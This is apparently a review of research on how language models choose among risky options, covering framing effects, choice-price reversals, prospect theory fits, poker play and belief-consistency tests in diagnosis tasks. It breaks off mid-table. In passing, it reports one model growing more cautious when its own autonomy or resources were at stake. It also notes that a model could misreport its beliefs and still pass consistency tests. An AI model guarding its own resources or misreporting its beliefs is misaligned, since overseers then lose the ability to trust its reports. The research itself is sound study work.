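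In a smaller test of three models, restating the probabilities in a standard form reduced the rate of changes in advice from 34.2% to 6.7%. This suggests that the wording of the probabilities caused most of the changes. But some of the reduction would be expected anyway, because the standard form also makes the two prompts more alike.

Tests that record only a model's final choices can miss the influence of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In an edited version of a framing task, Jev took the certain option in all 1,000 answers, under both wordings and in both orders. Yet the loss wording lowered the probability it gave the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points. In the original version of the task, the loss wording raised that probability instead.

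### Same numbers, different situations

Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning) on different stories that used the same numbers. Each story had three options: a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points. All three have an expected value of 0.5 points. The stories ranged from a company merger to a naval crisis, with one version emphasizing gains and another emphasizing losses.

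In a story about a championship game, the models took the riskiest option in 0.8% of gain versions and 85.6% of loss versions. Payne interprets this as the pattern of prospect theory, in which people take more risks to avoid losses. But the team is tied in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version, with two minutes left in both. A coach who cares only about winning the title should take the certain half-point lead when tied, but has no reason to prefer any option when 15 points behind, because none can win the game. Since the utility of points depends on the situation, the models' choices are compatible with outcome mediation.

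A career story produced the opposite pattern. The models took the guaranteed job 87.2% of the time when their industry was in decline, but 41.6% of the time when the story emphasized new opportunities. Again, a secure job may be worth more to someone whose industry is in decline. In the merger story, the models chose the safe option about equally often in the loss version (65.6%) and the gain version (62.4%).

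Translation comes closer to keeping the outcomes fixed. Payne wrote one border dispute scenario in both English and French, with the same story and numbers. In the gain version, the models chose to negotiate, the safe option, 67.5% of the time in English but only 40.0% in French. In the loss version, the shares were almost the same, at 25.2% and 24.8%. The difference in the gain version is too large to be chance if the roughly 120 answers per language are independent. The French wording may still suggest a slightly different situation, which a second, independent translation would help check.

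The framing effects disappeared when Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation. GPT-4o called the options equally good in 98% of answers, and o3 did so in 100%. But the notation came with an instruction to use a linear value function, under which all three options are tied, so the answer followed from the prompt. When they had to pick one option, both models always took the certain one. This could reflect a preference for certainty or for the first option listed, since the certain option comes first in the printed prompt.

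Payne found no systematic difference between models that reasoned and those that didn't. This seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ in whether arithmetic can decide the choice. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, a model can multiply payoffs by odds and take the larger result. In Payne's stories, the same calculation gives equal results for both options. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the model must also judge how good or bad the outcomes are. Ge and colleagues classed Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, yet it changed about a third of its advice when Zhang and colleagues changed the wording. Reasoning may therefore make choices less sensitive to presentation mainly when arithmetic is enough to decide them.

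### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Researchers can also measure an agent's preference between two bets by asking it to price each one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the comparison between choices and prices to 1971 experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Participants chose between two bets and, separately, stated the guaranteed sum that each was worth to them. They often chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Under expected utility, the two methods should agree, because the bet an agent prefers must be worth the larger guaranteed sum to it.

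In 2026, one researcher ran a preregistered version of this experiment on language models and published the results in a forum post, with a paper still in progress. The experiment used 25,920 queries to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In 28 pairs of bets, one bet was safer and the other had a larger prize. In eight more pairs, one bet dominated the other. Each model chose between the bets in one context, gave a selling price for each in two others, and answered every question ten times.

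Suppose a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time. When the researcher compares its separate prices, the safer bet has the higher price in 30% of comparisons, the riskier bet has the higher price in 60%, and the remaining 10% are ties. Splitting the ties evenly means that the safer bet is priced higher 35% of the time. If we match choices and prices at random, they disagree when the model chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher, or the reverse:

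0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59

The inconsistency rate is therefore 59%. In the main prompt format, the rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. An agent that chose and priced at random would have a rate of about 50%, so the 48.4% figure alone doesn't show a systematic conflict.

The study also calculated the minimum possible disagreement between choices and price comparisons, however one pairs them. In the example, the safer bet gets 80% of the choices but wins only 35% of the price comparisons, so at least 45% of the pairs must disagree. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. Random answers would also produce a minimum above zero, because ten of them rarely split exactly evenly, but by a rough calculation it would average about 17%, well below either figure.

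The models' choices and prices mostly disagreed in the same direction as people's do. The models chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases at the lowest settings and 25.4% at the highest. The opposite combination fell from 9.5% to 5.3%. Inconsistency was low on pairs with a dominant bet, so the models could compare bets when chance and prize didn't favor different ones.

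Reasoning helped all four models, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The total rate fell by 17.7 points but the lower bound by only 7.1, so about three fifths of the improvement came from the models varying their answers to the same question less. The remaining conflict between choices and prices was harder to remove. The models also wrote about ten times as much visible text on average at higher reasoning settings, although Gemini became more consistent without writing more.

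One explanation is that a choice draws attention to the chance of winning, while a request for a dollar price draws attention to the prize. The response format would then change how much weight the odds receive, contrary to outcome mediation. The models might also have learned the pattern from published examples of the human experiment. But a model might instead treat the selling price as an opening offer and set it above what the bet is worth to it when the possible prize is large. Asking for the sure sum that the model rates as exactly as good as the bet would make this less likely.

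### Prices that contradict one another

The prices may not fit a single utility function, even when nothing is uncertain. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked how much the user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to like it exactly as much as another.

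Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for flight A and $360 for flight B. If A costs $250 and B costs $280, the user gains $50 from A and $80 from B, so B's price would have to rise by $30 to make the two offers equally good. If the model instead estimates that B's price would have to fall by $10, the two results differ by $40, and the first favors B while the second favors A.

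Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between answers can't easily explain the conflicts. The two ways of calculating the difference between offers gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Clear reversals of the preferred offer were much rarer, ranging from 2% (GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B) to 12.5% (Claude Opus 4.8), so the two calculations often favored the same offer but differed on how much better it was. Even the best-fitting set of values differed from the average answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

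Counting only significant disagreements can understate a model's inconsistency. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant disagreements (42%) but the largest error on hotels (45% of the typical price). Its answers probably varied more, which made real conflicts harder to detect. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, so a tight budget could produce some disagreement without any inconsistency.

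None of these questions involved a lottery, and the models estimated a described user's preferences rather than stating their own, so the study can't show how models respond to odds. It does matter for experiments that use stated prices as utilities. If the differences in utility between outcomes change with the question, a predicted lottery choice can change too, even when the odds and outcomes stay the same.

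## Risk attitudes and probability weights fitted to choices

An experimenter can infer how much an agent values a gamble from a series of choices, without asking for the value directly. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 points (otherwise nothing) and a sure number of points, which rose from 5 to 15 in steps of one. They asked each question 50 times. The sure amount at which an agent switches from the gamble is called its certainty equivalent. It was 7.57 points for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that maximizes its expected points will gamble when the sure amount is 9 or less and may choose either option at 10, where they are tied. If it takes the sure points in a tie, its estimated switching point is about 9.5.

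An agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value. Expected utility theory allows this, because utility can rise more slowly than money. A common formula for such a utility function is

u(x) = x^σ

where σ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller σ means a stronger curve. GPT-4.1's switching point corresponds to a σ of about 0.71, since half of 20^0.71 is roughly 7.57^0.71. With many noisy choices, researchers put the difference in expected utility into the logit formula described earlier, and a computer searches for the σ that makes the observed choices most probable.

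### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory changes both parts of the expected utility calculation. Its value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually zero:

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

If λ is above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. A weighting function then replaces each probability p with a weight. The version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 is

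w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is 0.685, a 10% chance counts as 17% and a 90% chance as 77%, which is the usual pattern in people. When γ is 1.7, a 10% chance counts as only 2%. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses economist Drazen Prelec's common alternative, w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ), where γ bends the curve and δ raises or lowers it.

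A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise a smaller gain z has the value

w(p)v(x) + (1 − w(p))v(z)

The smaller prize gets the remaining weight. The 1979 version of the theory could instead weight each probability separately, which can violate stochastic dominance, as *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) notes. With γ at 0.685, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.45. For an agent that values money linearly, separate weighting would make an even chance of $100 or $99 worth 0.45 × $199, or about $90, which is less than the smaller prize.

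Probability weighting is incompatible with expected utility even when it respects dominance. Take an agent that values money linearly and has a γ of 0.685. It treats an 80% chance of $4,000 as a 67% chance, worth about $2,660, and prefers a sure $3,000. After the common-ratio change, it treats the 25% chance of $3,000 as 29% and the 20% chance of $4,000 as 26%. These are worth about $880 and $1,030, so its preference reverses and it violates independence. (A weighted probability can still affect the choice only through the evaluation of outcomes, so weighting doesn't by itself contradict outcome mediation.)

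### One switching point with two explanations

Suppose an agent finds a 50% chance of $100 (otherwise nothing) as good as a sure $25. Its utility could be the square root of money, since 0.5 × √100 = √25, or it could value money linearly and treat the 50% chance as 25%. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) notes that in human data, too, a certainty equivalent (here, the $25) reflects both utility and probability weighting.

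Offering a larger prize doesn't distinguish an agent with square-root utility from one with linear utility that treats a 50% chance as 25%. Both value a 50% chance of $400 at $100. Changing only the odds doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, unless the experimenter assumes a particular weighting curve. The square-root agent values a 25% chance of $100 at $6.25, and so does a linear agent that treats 25% as 6.25%.

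The experimenter can separate them by raising the worse prize while keeping the odds at 50%. If the gamble pays $100 or $36, the square-root agent values it at (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6)² = $64, and the linear agent values it at 36 + 0.25 × 64 = $52. Once such choices have established the utility curve, the experimenter can fix the prizes at $100 and nothing and vary the odds. If the square-root curve is right, expected utility predicts that a 25% chance of $100 is valued at $6.25. A value of $9 would imply that the 25% chance gets a weight of √9/√100, or 30%. Two switching points are enough only if utility is a power of money, and a more flexible curve requires more.

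### Prospect theory fitted to seven models

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists designed for a 2010 study in Vietnam. The first two series have 14 pairs each, and within each series only the riskier option's top prize changes.

| Series | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% chance of $40, otherwise $10 | 10% chance of $68 to $1,700, otherwise $5 |
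| 2 | 90% chance of $40, otherwise $30 | 70% chance of $54 to $130, otherwise $5 |

Using both series helps separate the two explanations. In Series 1, an agent with square-root utility and undistorted odds switches to the riskier option at $600, and so does an agent with linear utility and a γ of 1.7. In Series 2, the first agent switches at $65 and the second at $56. A third series of seven pairs mixes gains and losses at even odds to measure λ.

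Each model answered every question 256 times. Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers, so they told the five open-weight models not to reason. They let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but prohibited them from calculating expected values. The results therefore can't show how these models choose when they are free to reason and calculate expected values.

| Model | σ (utility curve) | γ (weighting) | λ (losses) | Pseudo-R² | Average error |
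|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.332 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | 0.010 | 0.116 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.503 | 0.896 | 1.909 | 0.067 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | 1.213 | 0.225 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | 4.000 | 0.206 | 0.115 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | 1.499 | 0.225 | 0.134 |
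| People (2010 study) | 0.670 | 0.685 | 2.630 | – | – |

The average error is the gap between predicted and observed choice shares. The pseudo-R² measures the improvement over guessing 50% every time. Wang and colleagues required an error of at most 0.20 and a pseudo-R² of at least 0.10, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B did not meet this standard. They conclude that prospect theory describes some models but not others, and that it fits larger models better. The second conclusion is less well supported, since the theory fits the 14B Qwen model worse than the 7B one on both measures.

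Both measures also depend on how far a model's choice shares are from one half. If the shares are all close to one half, a fit can have a small error without explaining anything. A model that chose 70–30 in every pair would have a pseudo-R² of only 0.12, even if the theory predicted every share exactly.

Noise also affects the estimates of σ, because the fitted formula has no separate parameter for it. In the last pair of Series 2, the safer option is worth $39 on average and the riskier one $92.50. For a risk-neutral agent with undistorted odds, the logit formula predicts that the safer option is chosen almost 0% of the time. With a σ of 0.5, the difference in utility is 2.4 and the predicted share rises to 8%. A risk-neutral model that chooses the safer option by mistake 8% of the time on this pair could therefore look like a risk-averse model with a σ near 0.5. All seven estimates lie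 between 0.43 and 0.60, so they may partly measure noise. Wang and colleagues describe the models as slightly less risk-averse than people, but a lower σ means a more strongly curved utility function, so the estimates suggest that the models are more risk-averse.

The loss parameters are even less reliable. Values of 0.010 and 4.000 recur and appear to be the limits of the search, so the fit may not have found a best value for three models. The order of the options could also distort the estimates, because the printed prompt lists the riskier option first and the paper describes shuffling the lotteries but not the options.

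Wang and colleagues tested the fit only on the choices that produced it, not on new ones. The confidence intervals don't test it on new choices either, because they come from choices simulated with the fitted formula. Llama 3.1 8B has a narrow σ interval, 0.578 to 0.592, although its predicted shares are wrong by 33 percentage points on average. A better test would fit σ and γ to some pairs, then compare the predictions for the remaining pairs with those of an expected utility fit with γ fixed at 1.

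### Odds given in words

Wang and colleagues also measured what probability a phrase such as "likely" represents for each model. The model chose between two chances of winning $100, one stated as a number from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points and the other described in words. Because the prize is the same, the utility of money and the weighting curve cancel out. If the model treats the phrase as a probability, it should switch from the verbal option to the numerical one when the stated chance reaches that probability. The table compares some of the results with human judgments from an earlier study by Belem and colleagues.

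| Phrase | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 87.9% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| likely | 80% | 41.8% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 50.1% | 45.7% |
| possible | 60% | 36.3% | 52.2% | 55.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| uncertain | 50% | 35.5% | 48.1% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| unlikely | 25% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

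The phrases fall in roughly the same order for most models, but the values differ greatly. Wang and colleagues consider the values broadly consistent with human judgments, which is hard to accept for "likely" and even harder for "possible". For Llama 3.1 8B, "likely" and "unlikely" are only 8 points apart.

Values near 2.5% also don't mean the model has a precise estimate. The lowest stated chance was 5%, so the method gives 2.5% when a model always chooses the stated chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, nearly always took a 5% chance over an "unlikely" one. It may interpret the word as a tiny chance, or it may avoid vague odds, which is the ambiguity aversion discussed earlier.

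The researchers then put the phrases into the original lotteries and refitted the parameters for the five open-weight models. The table gives the new estimates of γ.

| Model | Numbers only | Words in the safer option | Words in the riskier option | Words in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 | 0.755 | 1.020 | 1.478 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 0.535 | 1.413 | 1.332 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.645 | 0.985 | 1.035 | 0.987 |
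| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.896 | 0.983 | 1.455 | 1.742 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.614 | 0.664 |

The probability-weighting parameter γ changed little when the words appeared only in the safer option, except in Qwen2.5 7B, whose estimates were unstable. When the words appeared in the riskier option, three models went from overweighting small chances to underweighting them or weighting them almost as stated, while Qwen2.5 32B overweighted them more. The loss parameter also changed, rising from 1.21 to 2.01 in Qwen2.5 32B when the riskier option used words. Wang and colleagues conclude that models choose differently when the prompt expresses equivalent odds differently.

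But the verbal odds often weren't equivalent to the numerical odds they replaced. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10% and "almost certain" replaced 90%. The model's switching points for these phrases were 46% and 97.5%. The researchers scaled each pair of values to add up to 100%, which gives 32% and 68%, far from 10% and 90%. The same calculation gives 26% and 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 22% and 78% for Mistral 7B. Only the two smaller Qwen models had close matches for both pairs of odds. The new fits used the rescaled odds, but the prompts contained only the words, and the models may not have rescaled anything. Changes in γ could therefore come from differences in the probabilities the model assigned to the phrases, as well as in how it used those probabilities.

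### Newer models and predictions beyond the fit

Ge and colleagues fitted a similar formula with separate noise levels for gains and losses, so choice errors are not attributed to σ. However, they used only three pairs of options and the loss version of each pair, so many combinations of the four parameters could fit the choices.

The pairs can still rule out probability weighting as strong as the human benchmark in Wang and colleagues' table (γ = 0.685). A model that maximizes its expected payoff takes an 80% chance of $5,000 over a sure $3,500, and a 20% chance of $4 over a 10% chance of $7. With that γ, the first choice requires a σ above 1.14 and the second a σ below 0.73, so no power utility fits both. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like the payoff-maximizing agent, so they probably don't distort stated odds that strongly, though they might distort them slightly.

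Mikaelson and colleagues came closest to testing a fit on new choices. They offered models 16 gambles described only by numbers and fitted how the certainty equivalent depends on the size and spread of the prizes. They then compared the fit with choices in 21 other conditions, including stories about medicine, farming and the powers of an AI system. Claude Sonnet 5's certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from those predicted. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from the predictions only in a story about investing a pension fund. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than predicted in nine of the 13 stories, especially when its own autonomy or resources were at stake.

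Those four models were close to risk-neutral in the number-only gambles, though, so successfully predicting their choices mostly meant picking the option with the higher expected value. Every gamble also had 50% odds, so the experiment can't show how the models weight a 5% or 95% chance.

In a different experiment by the same researchers, four models became more cautious as the stakes rose, so parameters fitted at one scale may fail at another. The gamble paid half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value for certainty at $10 and 24% at $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to 8%. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. A power utility function would give the same percentage at every scale (6.7%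 for the square root), with or without a fixed distortion of the odds. So no single pair of σ and γ fits any of the four models across the whole range. Expected utility can still fit their choices if the utility function curves more sharply at high stakes.

Many newer models switch abruptly from gambling to taking the sure amount, which makes their parameters hard to estimate. If a model always gambles when the sure amount is 9 points and never when it is 10, its certainty equivalent lies somewhere in between, and many combinations of parameters predict the same choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* therefore does not interpret the loss and curvature parameters when the fitted choice model predicts at least 98% of choices. Parameters fitted to noisy choices can also be hard to interpret. Tak and colleagues found that in several models without reasoning, the fit implied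 that larger losses made a gamble more attractive. They regard this as a failure to represent the task rather than a taste for losses.

### Risk-taking in poker

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied six models in no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players see two private cards and decide whether to put chips into the pot before any shared cards appear. They measured how often each model entered a hand voluntarily and how often it raised the bet at that stage. Each model first played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself.

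In poker self-play, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered only 18% to 23%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro in between. When all six models played at one table, GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini more cautious, while the other four showed no significant change in how often they entered or raised. Self-play was therefore a rough guide to behavior against new opponents, although those four models' rates may still have changed.

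The researchers also raised the larger forced bet from 10 to 200 chips across four levels, while every player still started with 1,000. In straight-line fits to each model's rates, the share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by about 4.8 percentage points per level, while Gemini barely changed. GPT-5.4's raise rate fell more (3.7 points per level) than its entry rate (2.3 points). In a further test, most models became more cautious when only their own stack of chips was smaller.

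Rong and colleagues describe these patterns as risk profiles, but the game doesn't separate attitudes to risk from beliefs. The prompts don't state the probability of winning, so a model that enters few hands may be risk-averse or may underestimate its hands. A player maximizing expected chips should also adapt to its opponents. If they fold often, raising becomes more profitable, which could explain why GPT-5.4 raised more at the mixed table. Higher forced bets likewise increase both the chips needed to enter and the pot to be won. The study fits no utility or probability weighting function, so these patterns can't test either one.

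### A model's own choices and its imitation of people

A model's choices can also reflect its estimate of human preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for themselves or for a person whose preferences they had to estimate. Kimi K3 switched to the sure points at 9.60 when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person, and Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 and 7.98. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol treated the two cases alike. A curve fitted to Kimi K3's choices for a person would describe its expectations about people, even though the odds and points were the same in both cases.

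Prompts that assign a persona raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier work by John Horton and colleagues reproduced prospect theory mainly by giving models personas, for example by telling them to act as if they were bad at math.

*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) tests how well language models predict people's valuations of lotteries. Its data are 4,459 certainty equivalents that 179 participants gave for 25 lotteries, and it scores models on answers held out from the examples they receive. This is a proper test of prediction, but a model could predict human valuations perfectly and still maximize expected value in its own choices. The held-out answers might also have been in a model's training data, since the human data are public.

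## Tests that use the model's own probability estimates

Outside experiments, people rarely tell a model the odds. A model that advises someone on whether to see a doctor has to estimate the chance of illness from the symptoms. Tests with stated odds skip that step, so they can't show whether the model's own estimate affects its advice. Implicit lotteries require the model to estimate the odds itself, but the experimenter then has to guess which odds it used.

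Researchers can instead ask the model for a probability and check whether its decisions fit the answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) relates this approach to a philosophical view that Goldstein and Lederman summarized in 2025. On that view, which allows for inaccurate beliefs, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

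### A noisy agent with unknown utilities

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that sees some evidence, such as a patient's age and test results, and forms a belief about an unknown state, such as whether the patient is ill. The agent may choose at random to some extent. It gives each action a a probability q(a), and it picks these probabilities to maximize

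Σ q(a)EU(a) − C(q)

Here EU(a) is the action's expected utility under the agent's belief, and C is a penalty that depends on the choice probabilities. C must be strictly convex, which guarantees a single best set of probabilities. If C is Σ q(a) ln q(a), the agent follows the logit formula described earlier. Other versions of C cover every random utility model, as well as agents that are penalized for departing from a default habit.

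The paper assumes that utility doesn't depend on the evidence, so the evidence can affect the choice only through the agent's belief. This implies decision-sufficiency. If the agent puts two patients' risk at 30%, it must choose each action with the same probability for both, however different their symptoms are. Its decisions then carry no information about which of the patients at 30% are ill.

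Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness and diagnoses illness in 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 are ill (60%), compared with 18 of the other 80 (22.5%), the model's decisions contain information that its reported probabilities leave out. An expected utility maximizer that believed the reported probabilities could not make these decisions. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's utilities. Yamin and colleagues show that it also holds for prospect theory, so neither risk aversion nor probability weighting can explain a failure on this test.

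An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would satisfy sufficiency, so Yamin and colleagues also require monotonicity, which means that decisions must move with the reported probability. With two actions, how often the agent chooses either one can't rise and then fall as the probability increases. For more actions, let d(a) be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. An action's expected utility changes by d(a) for each unit of probability, so a higher probability of illness favors actions with a higher d(a). If q(a) is the probability of choosing action a, monotonicity requires the average Σ q(a)d(a) never to fall as the reported probability rises, and to rise whenever the choice probabilities change.

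The experimenter doesn't know d(a), so the test searches for values that satisfy the condition. For example, a model might diagnose no illness at low probabilities, defer at intermediate ones and diagnose illness at high ones. Setting d to 0, 0.5 and 1 for these actions makes the average rise throughout, so the model passes. If the model instead diagnosed illness at both low and high probabilities and no illness in between, only equal values would work, and the test excludes those.

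### What passing both tests establishes

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are together sufficient as well as necessary, provided that C is allowed to be convex without being strictly convex. If a model's reports and decisions satisfy both, some agent of this kind could believe the reported probabilities and produce the same pattern of reports, decisions and true states. So without assumptions about utility, these data provide no further grounds for rejecting the reports.

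The theorem shows only that such an agent exists, not that the model calculates expected utilities or would pass on other cases. The agent's utility function may be strange. A model that diagnosed illness less often as its reported probability of illness rose could pass both tests, because the matching agent would prefer wrong diagnoses. Yamin and colleagues compare a pass to a failed attempt to falsify the model's reported probabilities, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

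### Four diagnosis tasks

The experiment used four medical questions. Those on structural heart disease and diabetes relied on real data, from electrocardiogram records and a health survey respectively. Those on fever and infant crying relied on probability models that a pediatrics expert had built. The experiment tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

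For each question, the researchers took 200 patient descriptions with known outcomes and presented each one to the model five times. In one context, they asked the model for the probability of the condition. In another, they asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "no" on whether it could decide as deferring, so the model had three possible actions.

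The researchers tested sufficiency by estimating how much information the action gives about the true state once the reported probability is known. The estimate was significantly above zero in all 16 combinations of model and task, so they rejected sufficiency. To see how much this matters, they trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict who was ill from the reported probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error on patients not used in training.

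| Model | Average reduction in error | Range across the four tasks | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −0.1% to 18.4% | 2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.9% to 9.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −3.5% to 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0% to 30.1% | 2 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, and for DeepSeek on infant crying, adding the action made the predictions worse. The information estimates look too high by comparison. The largest was 0.42, for Llama on infant crying. By a rough calculation, that much information would let an ideal predictor reduce the squared error by more than 40%, but the forest reduced it by 11%. The forest may have missed some patterns, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

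Repeated queries may be part of the reason, because the five rows for a patient all have the same true state and so contain less evidence than rows for five different patients. The researchers kept each patient's rows together when they trained and tested the forest, but they don't describe doing so for the information estimates. Shuffling the actions among patients with similar reports would show how high the estimates are when the action adds no information. Until someone runs that check, the eight clear improvements are better evidence against sufficiency than the 16 rejections.

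The models did better on monotonicity. The researchers sorted the reports into five groups, from low to high, and looked for values of d that made the average rise at every step where the choices changed. They found a clear rise in nine combinations. Six more, including all four on diabetes, were compatible with an average that never fell. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition, and the violation was small (−0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1).

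Llama's choices about infant crying had the largest monotonicity margin, 0.266, and the highest information estimate. A model's decisions can therefore follow its reported probabilities closely and still depend on something the reports omit.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with one another. If 40% of patients like this one smoke, and the risk is 50% for smokers and 20% for everyone else, the overall risk must be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a random forest trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. This is possible because an agent can act consistently on each of several probabilities even when they contradict one another.

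### When the report is a noisy copy of the belief

A model could fail the sufficiency test even though one belief guides all its decisions, if it reports that belief imprecisely. Suppose a model reports a 60% chance of illness for patients in two equally large groups. Its decisions rely on accurate beliefs of 50% for one group and 70% for the other, and it diagnoses illness only above 60%. The diagnosis then shows which group a patient belongs to. Using the diagnosis to predict illness reduces the expected squared error from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to 0.23, the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.7 × 0.3. This 4% reduction is close to the averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek.

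Rounding has a much smaller effect. If the beliefs are 56% and 64% and the model rounds both to 60%, the reduction is less than 1%. But the models' reports varied when the researchers repeated the same question, with an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. This noise could explain much of the failure in the stronger models if many patients are close to a point where the decision switches. For patients far from those points, the decision gives little information about the hidden belief.

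Random noise is unlikely to explain Llama's 30% reduction on diabetes. For patients whose probability of diabetes Llama reported as 50%, a reduction that large would require hidden beliefs that were about 27 points above and below the report. Llama's reports varied by only about 4 points when the question was repeated. A distortion that differs between patients but stays the same each time could still be responsible, because repeating the question wouldn't reveal it.

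The paper doesn't correct for reporting noise. Its definition allows for randomness in the agent's choices but treats the report as equal to the belief. The closest check replaces each report with a recalibrated value that better matches how often patients with that report are ill. Sufficiency still failed in all 16 combinations, and the information estimates rose in 15 of them. This is evidence that poor calibration doesn't fully explain the failures, but it doesn't address noise. Patients with the same report still have the same value after recalibration, so recalibration can't recover information that the reports lost. It can also give different reports the same value, which may be why the estimates rose.

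A better check would average the five reports for each patient and repeat the sufficiency test. If the errors in the reports are independent, averaging reduces their variance to a fifth, and any failure they cause should shrink. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) measures belief this way, averaging five reports from a prompt that mentions no actions or payoffs.

A follow-up study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, also averaged five reports, but to check a different result, its estimates of how heavily each model weighs different errors. Averaging changed the typical estimate by less than 2%, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points had little effect. The estimates therefore seem robust to noisy reports, but neither check shows whether sufficiency would still hold after averaging.

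### Stakes and the reported probability

Prize independence requires a reported probability to stay the same when only the stakes change. For example, a patient's risk of heart disease is the same however harmful a missed diagnosis would be. If a model raises its estimate from 30% to 50% because a missed diagnosis would be more harmful, the estimate reflects both its belief and how it values the outcomes, and researchers can't use it to separate the two.

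Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the model that they would score its estimate by the squared difference from the true outcome. An agent gets the best expected score under that rule by reporting what it believes, so the announcement shouldn't change the report. In the follow-up, the prompt instead stated the penalties for a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral. The table gives typical differences between reports, in percentage points.

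| Model | Spread of repeated reports | Difference with a scoring rule | Difference with stated costs |
|---|---|---|---|
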